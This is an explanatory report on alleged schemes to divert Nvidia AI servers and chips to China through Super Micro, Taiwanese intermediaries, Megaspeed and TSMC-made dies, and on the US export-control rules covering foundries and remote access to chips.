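Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, with $99.7 million of purchases, and then bought far more. Super Micro's compliance team noticed, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang then allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of helping to produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

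Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to carry out the first audit in late 2024. The company planned a stricter audit for August 2025. Prosecutors say the servers were gone by then, so Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with dummies, non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. Gerut reports that Sun planned for about 100 workers, forklift drivers, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. She puts the number of dummies in the hundreds, while prosecutors put it in the thousands in their announcement.

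Sun told Liaw afterwards that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. "That's spectacular!" Liaw replied, and he placed new orders within days. The indictment alleges that Super Micro's compliance worker was elsewhere during the audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for.

In December 2025 BIS sent its own officer to inspect Company-1's purchases. Sun and another broker allegedly reused some of the dummies. They loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, moved them to the boxes and replicas, and repacked everything while surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then met the officer, called himself "Michael" and said he worked for Company-1's law firm.

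If the indictment is accurate, the compliance staff were suspicious enough to stop shipments and demand a second audit. They did not reach a finding, and prosecutors say this was because colleagues senior to them, or closer to the customer, were working against them. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) called the scheme sophisticated and said that the compliance function had apparently not detected it, which would be only partly right on the prosecutors' account.

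### Where the New York case stands

According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy, covering export control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The March announcement had listed only the first three. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he has an agreement with prosecutors, whose terms on any cooperation are undisclosed, and that the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

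Sun's guilty plea makes it much harder to argue that no diversion took place. It does less to establish whether Liaw was involved. A conspiracy needs at least two people, but Sun could have conspired with the other broker or with Company-1's executives, and a jury is not allowed to treat one man's guilty plea as proof against another. Sun's testimony, if he gives any, would matter far more.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Liaw's lawyer had revealed that a grand jury had ordered Super Micro to hand over documents, and argued that some could help the defence. Chang was still a fugitive in October.

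The identities of the final buyers are still uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports that Company-1 was a Thai corporation and that its servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Alibaba denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware, and no court has tested the claim.

Super Micro says it was a victim. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by two independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, notes that the company gave little detail. The finding about current managers does not cover Liaw, who resigned from the board the day after the court unsealed the charges. The directors also found no evidence that controlled products were sold to banned companies. This is consistent with the indictment, in which the direct customer was a company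 that Super Micro was apparently allowed to supply. The company dismissed or disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

Super Micro's earlier internal review is a reason for caution about the current one. In 2024 another director examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade the controls or knew of any diversion, although the alleged scheme was already under way. In 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. Nobody accused the founders of wrongdoing in that case, and it proves nothing about the current one, but it gave the company good reason to know how a sale through a third country works.

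The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, has demanded documents about Super Micro's customers, including Company-1. On 13 November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry, which is also investigating the chip buyer Megaspeed, complained that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent with its inquiry. Super Micro told Mint that it had been responsive.

### The Keelung case

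Taiwan's investigation became public in May 2026, when the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office had the coast guard search 12 homes and offices. The coast guard seized 50 AI servers, luxury cars and NT$9 million, and prosecutors began building a case against three detained suspects. Prosecutors said then that more than ten Super Micro servers had gone to Hong Kong through another place, but they did not yet know whether they had gone on to mainland China.

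Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people on 24 August. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the alleged scheme involved 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than any in the New York indictment. The defendants ordered the servers from Super Micro and produced false end-user documents saying they would install them in a rented server facility in Taiwan. According to prosecutors, 74 of the servers reached customers in China. The other 56 were on their way to a company in Japan when Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped them.

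According to The Korea Times (2026), 50 of the 74 servers went through Indonesia, eight went through Japan, and 16 went directly. Taipei Times also mentions Hong Kong as a transshipment point, so the two outlets may be classifying some shipments differently. For the direct shipments, false papers in Taiwan were apparently enough.

The defendants include two Super Micro employees, one from Nvidia, one from the hardware company Albatron Technology and one from Chief Telecom, which operates data centres. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* describes the Nvidia employee as a senior manager and says that one suspect is still at large. These employers handle most stages of a legitimate sale, from supplying the chip to running the data centre where the server is supposed to operate, so people in such positions could confirm one another's paperwork. The published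 summaries of the charges do not explain exactly what each defendant did.

The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* says the method relied on documents rather than technical means. According to The Korea Times, eight defendants are charged with breach of trust and forging documents, and three of them are also charged with embezzlement. The ninth is accused in a related case of siphoning money from a distributor. The Korea Times reports that prosecutors want prison terms of up to five years for seven of the defendants, while TaiwanPlus reports that the longest term requested is six years.

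Charges of forgery and breach of trust let Taiwanese prosecutors build the smuggling case on lies that people told in Taiwan to companies in Taiwan. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the United States would have required a licence. US licensing rules are not Taiwanese law, and Taiwan has tightened its own controls but only plans to align them with the American ones.

Breach of trust in Taiwan means, roughly, that someone who manages another's affairs violates that duty, for unlawful gain or to do harm, and causes a loss. The victim is therefore the employer or the company whose business the defendant handled. This probably explains why prosecutors made two points that would be irrelevant in an ordinary smuggling case. They said that the defendants were "fully aware" of Nvidia's and Super Micro's rigorous internal controls, which bears on the duty, and that the scheme had increased the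 companies' compliance costs, which bears on the loss. Although 74 servers got through those controls, prosecutors have an interest in describing them as rigorous, because it is harder to show that a worker breached a duty if nobody enforced the rules.

Nvidia replied that it had found no sign that its employee knew of the diversion. This does not directly contradict the allegation about internal controls, because a manager can know the company's procedures and still believe a customer's false story. But if the manager did not know of the diversion, the case against them is weak, since breach of trust requires intent. Nvidia has seen its own records but has an interest in the answer, and no court has yet examined either version.

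### Are servers too big to smuggle?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He argued that a system with the company's latest chips weighed nearly two tons and that nobody would be carrying it off in a backpack. In December 2025, the month in which Sun allegedly prepared his dummies for the BIS officer, Nvidia called reports of such smuggling schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo.

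Huang was describing a full rack with 72 chips, but the servers in these two cases are smaller. A server with eight chips typically weighs a little over 100 kilograms, about as much as a large refrigerator, and travels on a pallet. About 1,600 of these servers, the number $510 million would buy, weigh roughly 200 tonnes, which two or three large cargo aircraft could carry. That is an ordinary quantity of freight for a logistics company, which Company-1 allegedly used.

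In both cases, prosecutors say that the servers moved through normal commercial channels and that the defendants hid the customer. Unmarked boxes helped after the servers reached Southeast Asia, but nobody needed to conceal them on the way there because Super Micro believed it was making a lawful delivery. The argument also assumes that smugglers must hide the object, but a bigger machine does not make it harder to lie about the customer.

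Size does help the authorities, because heavy goods have to pass through ports and airports where officials may inspect them. Taiwanese customs stopped 56 of the 130 servers, or 43%, which is the strongest support for Huang's view in either case. The other 74 got through, and nobody appears to have intercepted the shipments in the New York case. Size also made the cover-up harder. Pretending to store 2,000 servers requires 2,000 objects of the right shape, three warehouses and, by Sun's estimate, about 100 workers. Prosecutors now have the messages in which Sun organised this.

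Sun's plea already makes it very hard to defend the claim that servers are too large to smuggle, and the evidence from Taiwan would refute it if prosecutors prove their case. A full two-ton rack may still be harder to divert than an eight-chip server, but neither case tests this.

### What an end-use check can establish

An inspector who finds a correctly labeled box in a warehouse learns only that the box was there that day. The inspector still doesn't know whether it held a working server or whether the customer will keep that server. The August 2025 audit allegedly failed on the simplest of these points, because the servers were not in the boxes and the person who should have opened some of them was elsewhere.

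A manufacturer can compare a server's serial number with its sales records, which would expose a substitute that had no number or the wrong one. But if the number is on a sticker, someone can move it with a hair dryer. To be confident that the machine is real, the inspector has to switch it on and read the identity stored in the chips, or at least open a random sample of the machines. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* calls the hair-dryer scene the most precise image yet of how US chip controls work in practice, but the scene comes from a single case and is little evidence of how inspections go when nobody cheats.

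The warehouses should have raised doubts even if every server in them had been genuine. AI servers lose value quickly, and a customer who pays hundreds of millions of dollars for them normally wants them running. At about ten kilowatts each, 2,107 servers would draw more than 20 megawatts, which would require a substantial data centre with a large electricity contract. An auditor could have asked for the contract, visited the data centre and measured the load. Prosecutors say Chang helped produce false leases, which suggests that someone in compliance asked where the servers would go but accepted documents as proof.

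Another weakness of checks by the seller's own staff is that the company and the people who know the customer best both earn money from the sale. In this case, those people allegedly chose one auditor, learned when the next would arrive and controlled what that auditor could see. A company can reduce the problem if auditors report to someone outside the sales department, pay for their own travel and arrive without notice. It cannot remove it entirely, because an executive as senior as Liaw may be able to overrule whoever sends them.

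A government inspector earns no commission on sales and can threaten prosecution, because lying to one is a crime. But BIS usually has to arrange access beforehand, which gives the company time to prepare. According to prosecutors, Sun had enough warning to relabel the dummies before the December visit.

The visit may still have been useful. According to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a federal officer about servers that had already gone to China, and three months later the cameras' footage of his preparations was part of the government's case. An inspection can produce evidence against people who deceive the inspectors, although by then the servers are out of reach. Location verification, which uses technical methods to check where a chip is after its sale, would at least not depend on a sticker.

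## What company and regulatory records show about buyers outside China

Prosecutors in the smuggling cases say the customer named on the invoice was not the real buyer. A company outside China can also buy restricted chips in its own name and run them in its own data centre, which leaves no false labels or dummy servers for investigators to find. The purchase may be legal, depending on who owns the company, whether it is buying for somebody else and whether the chips stay where they are. Most of the public evidence on those points comes from company registers, accounts and trade records.

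The largest known case involves Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company in Singapore. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company had become the biggest buyer of Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026).

### Who owned Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a "neocloud", a company that buys AI chips and rents out time on them. Its data centres are in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its clients include Alibaba. According to ABP Live, Washington did not want Chinese companies to own data centres full of Nvidia chips, but it tolerated them renting time in data centres owned by others. Megaspeed could therefore serve Chinese clients openly, provided it was not a Chinese company itself.

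Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, and took its current name in March 2023. C4ADS, a research organisation in Washington, found from corporate documents that Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, became the controlling shareholder that month, according to Știrile ProTV's *Compania Megaspeed susține că Alice Huang, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia*. In November 2023 ownership passed to a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. Four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, Financial Express' *What is Megaspeed?* reports. Business filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) show another layer of ownership. Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed, and Tan is a director of both.

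Also in November 2023, sellers began to need a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. Megaspeed's previous owner was Huang Le Limited. If Huang Le was headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong, which US rules treat as part of China, the sale of Megaspeed removed a licence requirement just as it came into force. Nobody has shown that the rule prompted the sale, and the timing may be a coincidence. A careful supplier would still have wanted to know who paid for the shares and who made the company's decisions afterwards.

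The person running Megaspeed may have been Alice Huang. Khaleej Times cites media reports that she stepped down as managing director in November 2023, but the US government says she was chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Either she came back or she never really stopped running the company. A supplier who checked only the owner's nationality would have missed this. The 2023 rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, and where its managers run it from is relevant to that. For this reason, The National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), on the guidance that BIS issued in May 2026, advises exporters to investigate control as well as ownership.

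### What the accounts and trade records add

Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from nothing to $294 million. It lost $20 million after tax. Its cash flow statement shows only $844,555 going into investments in 2024 and $10 million coming in from financing in 2023.

Those figures do not explain how the company paid for its hardware. A business that has raised $10 million and makes a loss can acquire $3 billion of assets only if others supply most of the money, for example through loans, supplier credit or advance payments from customers. This is not unusual for neoclouds, which often borrow against their chips and contracts. But if a Chinese client put up the money, investigators could argue that Megaspeed was buying on that client's behalf.

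Early reports put Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion, including H100s and H800s (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). The New York Times later found in trade and transaction records that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, bought more than $4.8 billion of AI processors and server hardware between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Financial Express. At the Super Micro server price given by Taiwanese prosecutors, that would buy about 15,000 servers with 120,000 chips in total. The actual number could be much lower, because Megaspeed also advertises Nvidia's GB200 system, a much more expensive rack of 72 chips. Speedmatrix spent nearly twice as much as Company-1 did in the Super Micro case.

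Most of the chips in the earlier records came from the American arm of a Chinese company that Washington had penalised for supplying technology to the military. *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, Znews' Vietnamese summary of The New York Times' investigation, attributes this finding to the trade database ImportGenius. The finding suggests that Nvidia was often not the direct seller, so its own sales records might cover only part of Megaspeed's purchases.

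### The investigation, 2024 to 2026

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up signs that someone might be diverting chips. That September, a BIS official visited the company's data centre in Malaysia. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, which made officials worry that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspector left. Officials also suspected that some chips had already reached China but had no conclusive evidence, according to an Arabic account of the same investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*.

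Unopened boxes are ambiguous evidence, because a company spending billions of dollars on servers will take delivery of some before it has the space, power and cooling to run them. The inspector could have settled the question by recording the serial numbers and returning a few months later to check that the same machines were running. The published accounts mention no such visit to the Malaysian site.

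Business Today describes the investigation that followed, citing a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 17 November 2026. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

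Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion. Its spokesman described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud service with no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia's finding is compatible with its "no sell" decision, because a supplier can drop a customer under investigation without having found anything wrong itself. The description "small" is harder to reconcile with Megaspeed's purchases of at least $2 billion of equipment. The trade records also cover the eight months after Nvidia's decision. The later purchases may have been orders already in progress, or Megaspeed may have found other suppliers, but the published total is not broken down by date.

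Singapore is conducting its own, narrower inquiry. According to The Korea Times, the authorities are looking into "false declarations" about server purchases and whether servers that went to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the chips never entered Singapore. As in the Keelung case, Singapore's investigators are focusing on possible lies to local companies or officials rather than on breaches of American licensing rules. They did not find enough evidence to charge Alice Huang after the 2025 interview, though they later barred her from returning to the country.

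Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, it said there was no evidence that it had illegally transferred chips. In November 2026, it announced that it had hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation, and said that verifiable evidence did not support recent press claims about its business.

### The Entity List rule of November 2026

BIS filed a rule on 23 November 2026 adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List Over Risk* (2026) lists them as Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion, and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia; and Megaspeed (Thailand). Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, BIS had to name the parent and subsidiaries individually, and the listing does not cover any sister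 company it missed. The rule took effect as soon as it was open to public inspection, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

Politics strongly influenced the date. BIS had been investigating Megaspeed for two years without listing it. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days, and the Treasury Secretary blamed the Commerce Secretary on television. The Commerce Department released the rule on 23 November, citing no new finding against Megaspeed.

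BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were involved in diversion or would become involved. It did not claim that any diversion had taken place or identify any chips that had reached an unauthorised user. The joint statement a week earlier announced no criminal charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang, and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

The rule names no parent for Apex, but CNBC, citing Reuters, identified it as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to defend itself. If Alibaba does own Apex, sellers had already needed a licence to supply it with advanced chips since November 2023, because its ultimate parent is Chinese. The listing would then mainly extend that requirement to everything else subject to the EAR.

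### What prosecutors would have to prove

Megaspeed's purchases could have broken US law in several ways, and each would require different evidence. If chips went to China, shipping papers or serial numbers might show it. If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, investigators would need records of who controlled it and from where. If it was a Singaporean company buying chips on behalf of a Chinese one, contracts and payments would matter most.

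BIS has made that last theory easier to argue. The 2023 licence requirement covers chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and many companies took this to mean the firm that received the hardware. In the preamble to its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS said the phrase had always covered more. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS includes cases in which a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. If Alibaba was using most of the computing power at a Megaspeed site, BIS could say that the chips there had needed a licence from the start.

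This seems unlikely to succeed in a criminal court. The National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing power, and that in 2025 BIS said it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited such services. Prosecutors would struggle to show that defendants knew their conduct was unlawful if they were following an interpretation of the rule that much of the industry shared, with some encouragement from the regulator. Prosecutors would avoid this problem if they could prove that chips had physically gone to China.

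### The missing footnote

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, objected to the Megaspeed listing as soon as it appeared. He wrote that BIS had left out the provision that would have stopped the company from buying AI chips, and that the listing therefore had "ZERO effect", according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026).

The provision, known as footnote 4, applies a special version of the foreign direct product rule to some companies on the Entity List. BIS attached it to the 13 Chinese entities it listed in October 2023, so foundries needed a licence before sending chips to them or to anyone acting for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. None of the seven companies in the Megaspeed rule has the footnote.

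Most Nvidia chips come from factories in Taiwan, and the listing covers them only if some version of the foreign direct product rule brings them under the EAR. Footnote 4 would have brought in almost any chip made with US technology. McGuire argued that without Footnote 4, the listing does not cover chips from Taiwan. He acknowledged that other new controls already required licences for high-end chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but he questioned what the listing added.

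BIS rejected this reading. According to Pereira, BIS spokesman Thomas Wackman said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, and a Commerce official added that existing rules already gave BIS jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that the separate advanced-computing version of the foreign direct product rule already brings powerful Nvidia and AMD chips under the EAR, so the listing applies to them even without a footnote.

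BIS has the stronger argument on AI chips. If the advanced-computing rule applies worldwide, as BIS confirmed only days before the listing, McGuire's claim of zero effect cannot be right. The listing is also stricter than the country controls, because sellers have some hope of getting a licence under those controls, while applications to supply Megaspeed face a presumption of denial. The listing would still apply if Megaspeed opened a data centre in a country not covered by the new country controls.

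McGuire's point does hold for other equipment. A network switch or a less powerful processor made in Taiwan may be outside the advanced-computing rule, so Megaspeed may still be able to buy it without a licence. AI data centres need a lot of such hardware. The omission also makes the listing depend on another rule, so the listing would cover less if BIS narrowed that rule. McGuire suggested that the omission was either an oversight or a deliberate attempt to limit the restrictions, but BIS has not said which.

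Neither version of the listing would take away the chips Megaspeed already has, but Malaysia may have more influence over them. Its trade ministry said it would advise data centre operators not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven companies, and a company that rents data centre space cannot run its servers without it. This is only advice, but operators who depend on American chips have a strong reason to follow it.

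### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

Megaspeed was buying Nvidia's chips, but a Chinese company that designs its own chips needs a foundry to make them. The most advanced foundries are outside China. The best known, TSMC in Taiwan, is not allowed to make AI chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company whose Ascend processors compete with Nvidia's. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019. In 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from foreign foundries, and TSMC says it stopped supplying the company that September.

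In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to analyse them, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. TSMC reported the discovery to the US Commerce Department. Reuters reported at the time that TSMC also stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because dies it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

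The evidence for the transfer is very strong. The layout and materials of a die show which factory's process made it, and TSMC did not dispute the finding, although it had strong reason to. The evidence about who was responsible is weaker. Sophgo may have acted as a front for Huawei, or someone further along the supply chain may have passed the dies on, and no trial has tested either explanation. The number of dies is also uncertain. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told him TSMC made more than two million of them. If that is roughly correct, this episode supplied far more AI hardware than all the smuggling cases described earlier, though each die was less powerful than an H100.

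The case also shows that the company placing the order can be in China. In 2024 a foundry could legally make many advanced chips for a Chinese designer if the finished product was below the performance limits and was not for a listed company. The foundry had to rely largely on its customer for both facts.

### Why foundries could not rely on their customers

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance that foundries should investigate when a customer ordered a chip for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. In its foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, BIS explained why this had not been enough. The guidance did not cover chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, some of which were powerful enough to need a licence. Contracts could also forbid a foundry to examine its customer's design files, and even with the files,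 the foundry might struggle to work out how fast the chip would be.

Packaging made the problem worse because after a foundry makes the bare die, another company often joins it to memory and other dies in a finished processor. Suppose a customer orders a 300-square-millimetre die on a process that fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. The die has about 27 billion transistors and no memory, so the old warning sign does not apply. If the customer then has another company package two of these dies with high-bandwidth memory, the foundry never sees the finished processor, which has about 54 billion transistors and may well be a restricted AI chip.

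Because of these gaps, BIS requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted. The transistor test for overcoming that presumption multiplies the area of each die by the transistor density of the process, as in the example, and adds up the results for the whole package. BIS chose this test because a foundry knows its own process and a packaging company can count the dies, so neither has to rely on the customer's claims. The limit is 30 billion transistors, so a package with two of the dies in the example would fail. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

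BIS also published lists of companies whose word it would accept, naming 33 chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 packaging companies. TSMC is among the packaging companies, although its dies had turned up in Huawei's processor only three months earlier. Its inclusion makes sense if BIS believed that TSMC's customer had deceived TSMC. The government also cannot enforce the rule without TSMC's cooperation. On the same day, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore, including Sophgo.

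This rule would probably have blocked an order like Sophgo's. A designer headquartered in China cannot be on the approved list, so without a licence its finished product would have had to pass the transistor test.

A front company in Taiwan or certain allied countries would have had an easier time, because BIS created a temporary category of "authorised" designers for firms headquartered there with no Chinese parent. These designers did not have to wait for BIS to vet them, but they had to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passed to BIS every quarter along with the quantities sold. The foundry also had to complete a questionnaire covering, among other things, whether the final destination was a freight forwarder and whether anyone seemed to be paying too much. But the category still relied on a designer's address and declared ownership, which front companies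 are set up to make look innocent.

The easy terms were due to end on 13 April 2026. After that, a designer could keep its authorised status only by applying for approval, and then for only 180 days. A week before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved it to 31 December to give designers more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

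### How the November 2026 rule tightened the exceptions

Another weakness of the January 2025 rule was that it relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, a general licensing scheme for AI chips that BIS had issued a few days earlier. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements. Foundries still had to presume that an unexplained chip was restricted, but the presumption may have had little practical effect for chips going to countries such as Singapore, where the older rules required no licence for most buyers.

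The rule BIS issued in November 2026, which is mainly about remote access and sales to Southeast Asia, fixed this. Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight also reports that BIS reduced the number of ways these companies can overcome the presumption. Both changes make the designer's identity more important and make it harder for a front company to get its chips made by describing them as something harmless.

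The rules also burden legitimate chip designers. A company headquartered outside Taiwan and the allied countries on BIS's lists cannot be authorised, however good its record, so it must already have approval or its production will be interrupted. Holland & Knight single out Israel, which has a large chip design industry. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still adjust these terms, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

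## Renting restricted chips from data centres abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips may still be able to rent time on them in another country. The chips stay in Malaysia or Singapore, and only data crosses the border. Until November 2026 much of the industry believed renting this way was legal, so it was an option for companies that would not have risked dealing with a smuggler.

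### How renting works

A company in Hangzhou that wants to train a language model can rent Nvidia servers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, from a cloud company. Its engineers upload the training data, or send it on hard drives if there is too much to upload, then log in from China and start the job. The distance hardly matters because the enormous amounts of data the chips exchange during training stay inside the data centre. Some weeks later the engineers download the finished model, which they can run in China on whatever chips they have.

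A customer renting chips abroad needs no false papers and doesn't have to maintain the machines. It can also use Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the B200 and B300 (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). But the customer depends on the operator, who knows who is paying and can end the service in minutes, whereas nobody outside China can do that to a smuggled server in Shenzhen.

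"Renting" can also mean leasing space, electricity and cooling in a data centre and installing one's own servers. The law on this arrangement was clearer, because the 2023 licence requirement applies to a Chinese-headquartered buyer wherever it puts the chips. The dispute is about renting chips that someone else owns.

### What is known about the scale

Evidence on the scale of this renting is mostly indirect. In the mid-2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced US chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. The National Law Review (2026) attributes this to data centres built to sell computing power to China, and probably also to chips shipped on to China. Import figures don't distinguish between chips that stay in these data centres and chips that are shipped on.

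Chinese AI companies also appear to want computing capacity abroad. Wong reports in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that Malaysia's trade ministry was examining press reports of a Chinese company training language models there on servers with Nvidia chips. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters found in November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before the US government could restrict it.

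Johor is the centre of the Malaysian market. Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026) reports that a high proportion of tenants there are Chinese. S&P Global expects pressure on rents, lost customers and extra capital spending to make it harder for data-centre operators to repay their debts.

A high share of Chinese tenants does not mean a high share of restricted chips, because tenants also fill the space they lease with ordinary processors, storage and less powerful AI chips. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) notes that Malaysia also hosts cloud services for social media and online shopping. A Chinese-owned video app could rent a lot of space in Johor to serve viewers in Indonesia without training a model for anyone in China.

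Figures for total capacity can mislead too. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister put the maximum electricity demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts. But actual demand in 2025 was 850 megawatts, 55% of the 1,550 approved, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. The minister's figure presumably includes a lot of unbuilt or unused capacity, so it is a poor basis for estimating how much computing power Chinese companies use.

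### Did the 2023 rule already cover renting?

In January 2009, long before it controlled AI chips, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. On this view, a customer in Hangzhou who uses a server in Johor has not received an export.

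BIS now maintains that the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the computing power.

The wording gives BIS a reasonable argument, because BIS could have written "to an entity", and "for" seems to mean something wider. If a Malaysian firm builds a data centre to a Chinese client's order, with the client's money and for the client's sole use, it is natural to say that the chips are for the client. This reading does not have to contradict the 2009 advice, which concerned the company providing the service, while the 2023 rule applied to whoever shipped the hardware.

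BIS's conduct is harder to reconcile with its reading. The 2023 text has no 50% test, and in the same document BIS asked for public comments on how to address Chinese companies' use of rented computing, which it would have had less reason to do if the rule had just restricted the most important cases. When BIS restated the licence requirement in May 2026, it did not require data centres to stop using the chips they had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

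BIS also called its November 2026 rule "a logical extension of existing controls" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The word "extension" suggests that the existing controls did not cover renting. BIS could reply that the old rule covered only a data centre's main user and that the new one adds smaller users. Morrison Foerster nevertheless describes BIS's claims about past deployments as "contestable".

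BIS is probably right about a data centre equipped for a single Chinese client. Its case is much weaker against a general cloud company whose Chinese customers happened to pass the 50% mark a year after the chips arrived. The licence requirement depended on what the exporter knew at the time of shipment, and a seller could not have foreseen that change.

BIS has told companies that broke the rule, under its current interpretation, to disclose the violation voluntarily. Disclosure usually reduces the penalty, but an operator that discloses may have to concede that its main business was unlawful, under an interpretation that a court might later reject.

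### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS also needs authority from Congress for any new restriction, and it is unclear whether renting out a server that stays in place counts as an export, reexport or transfer under the Export Control Reform Act. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because the agency thought it needed the extra power. The bill has some bipartisan support but has not become law.

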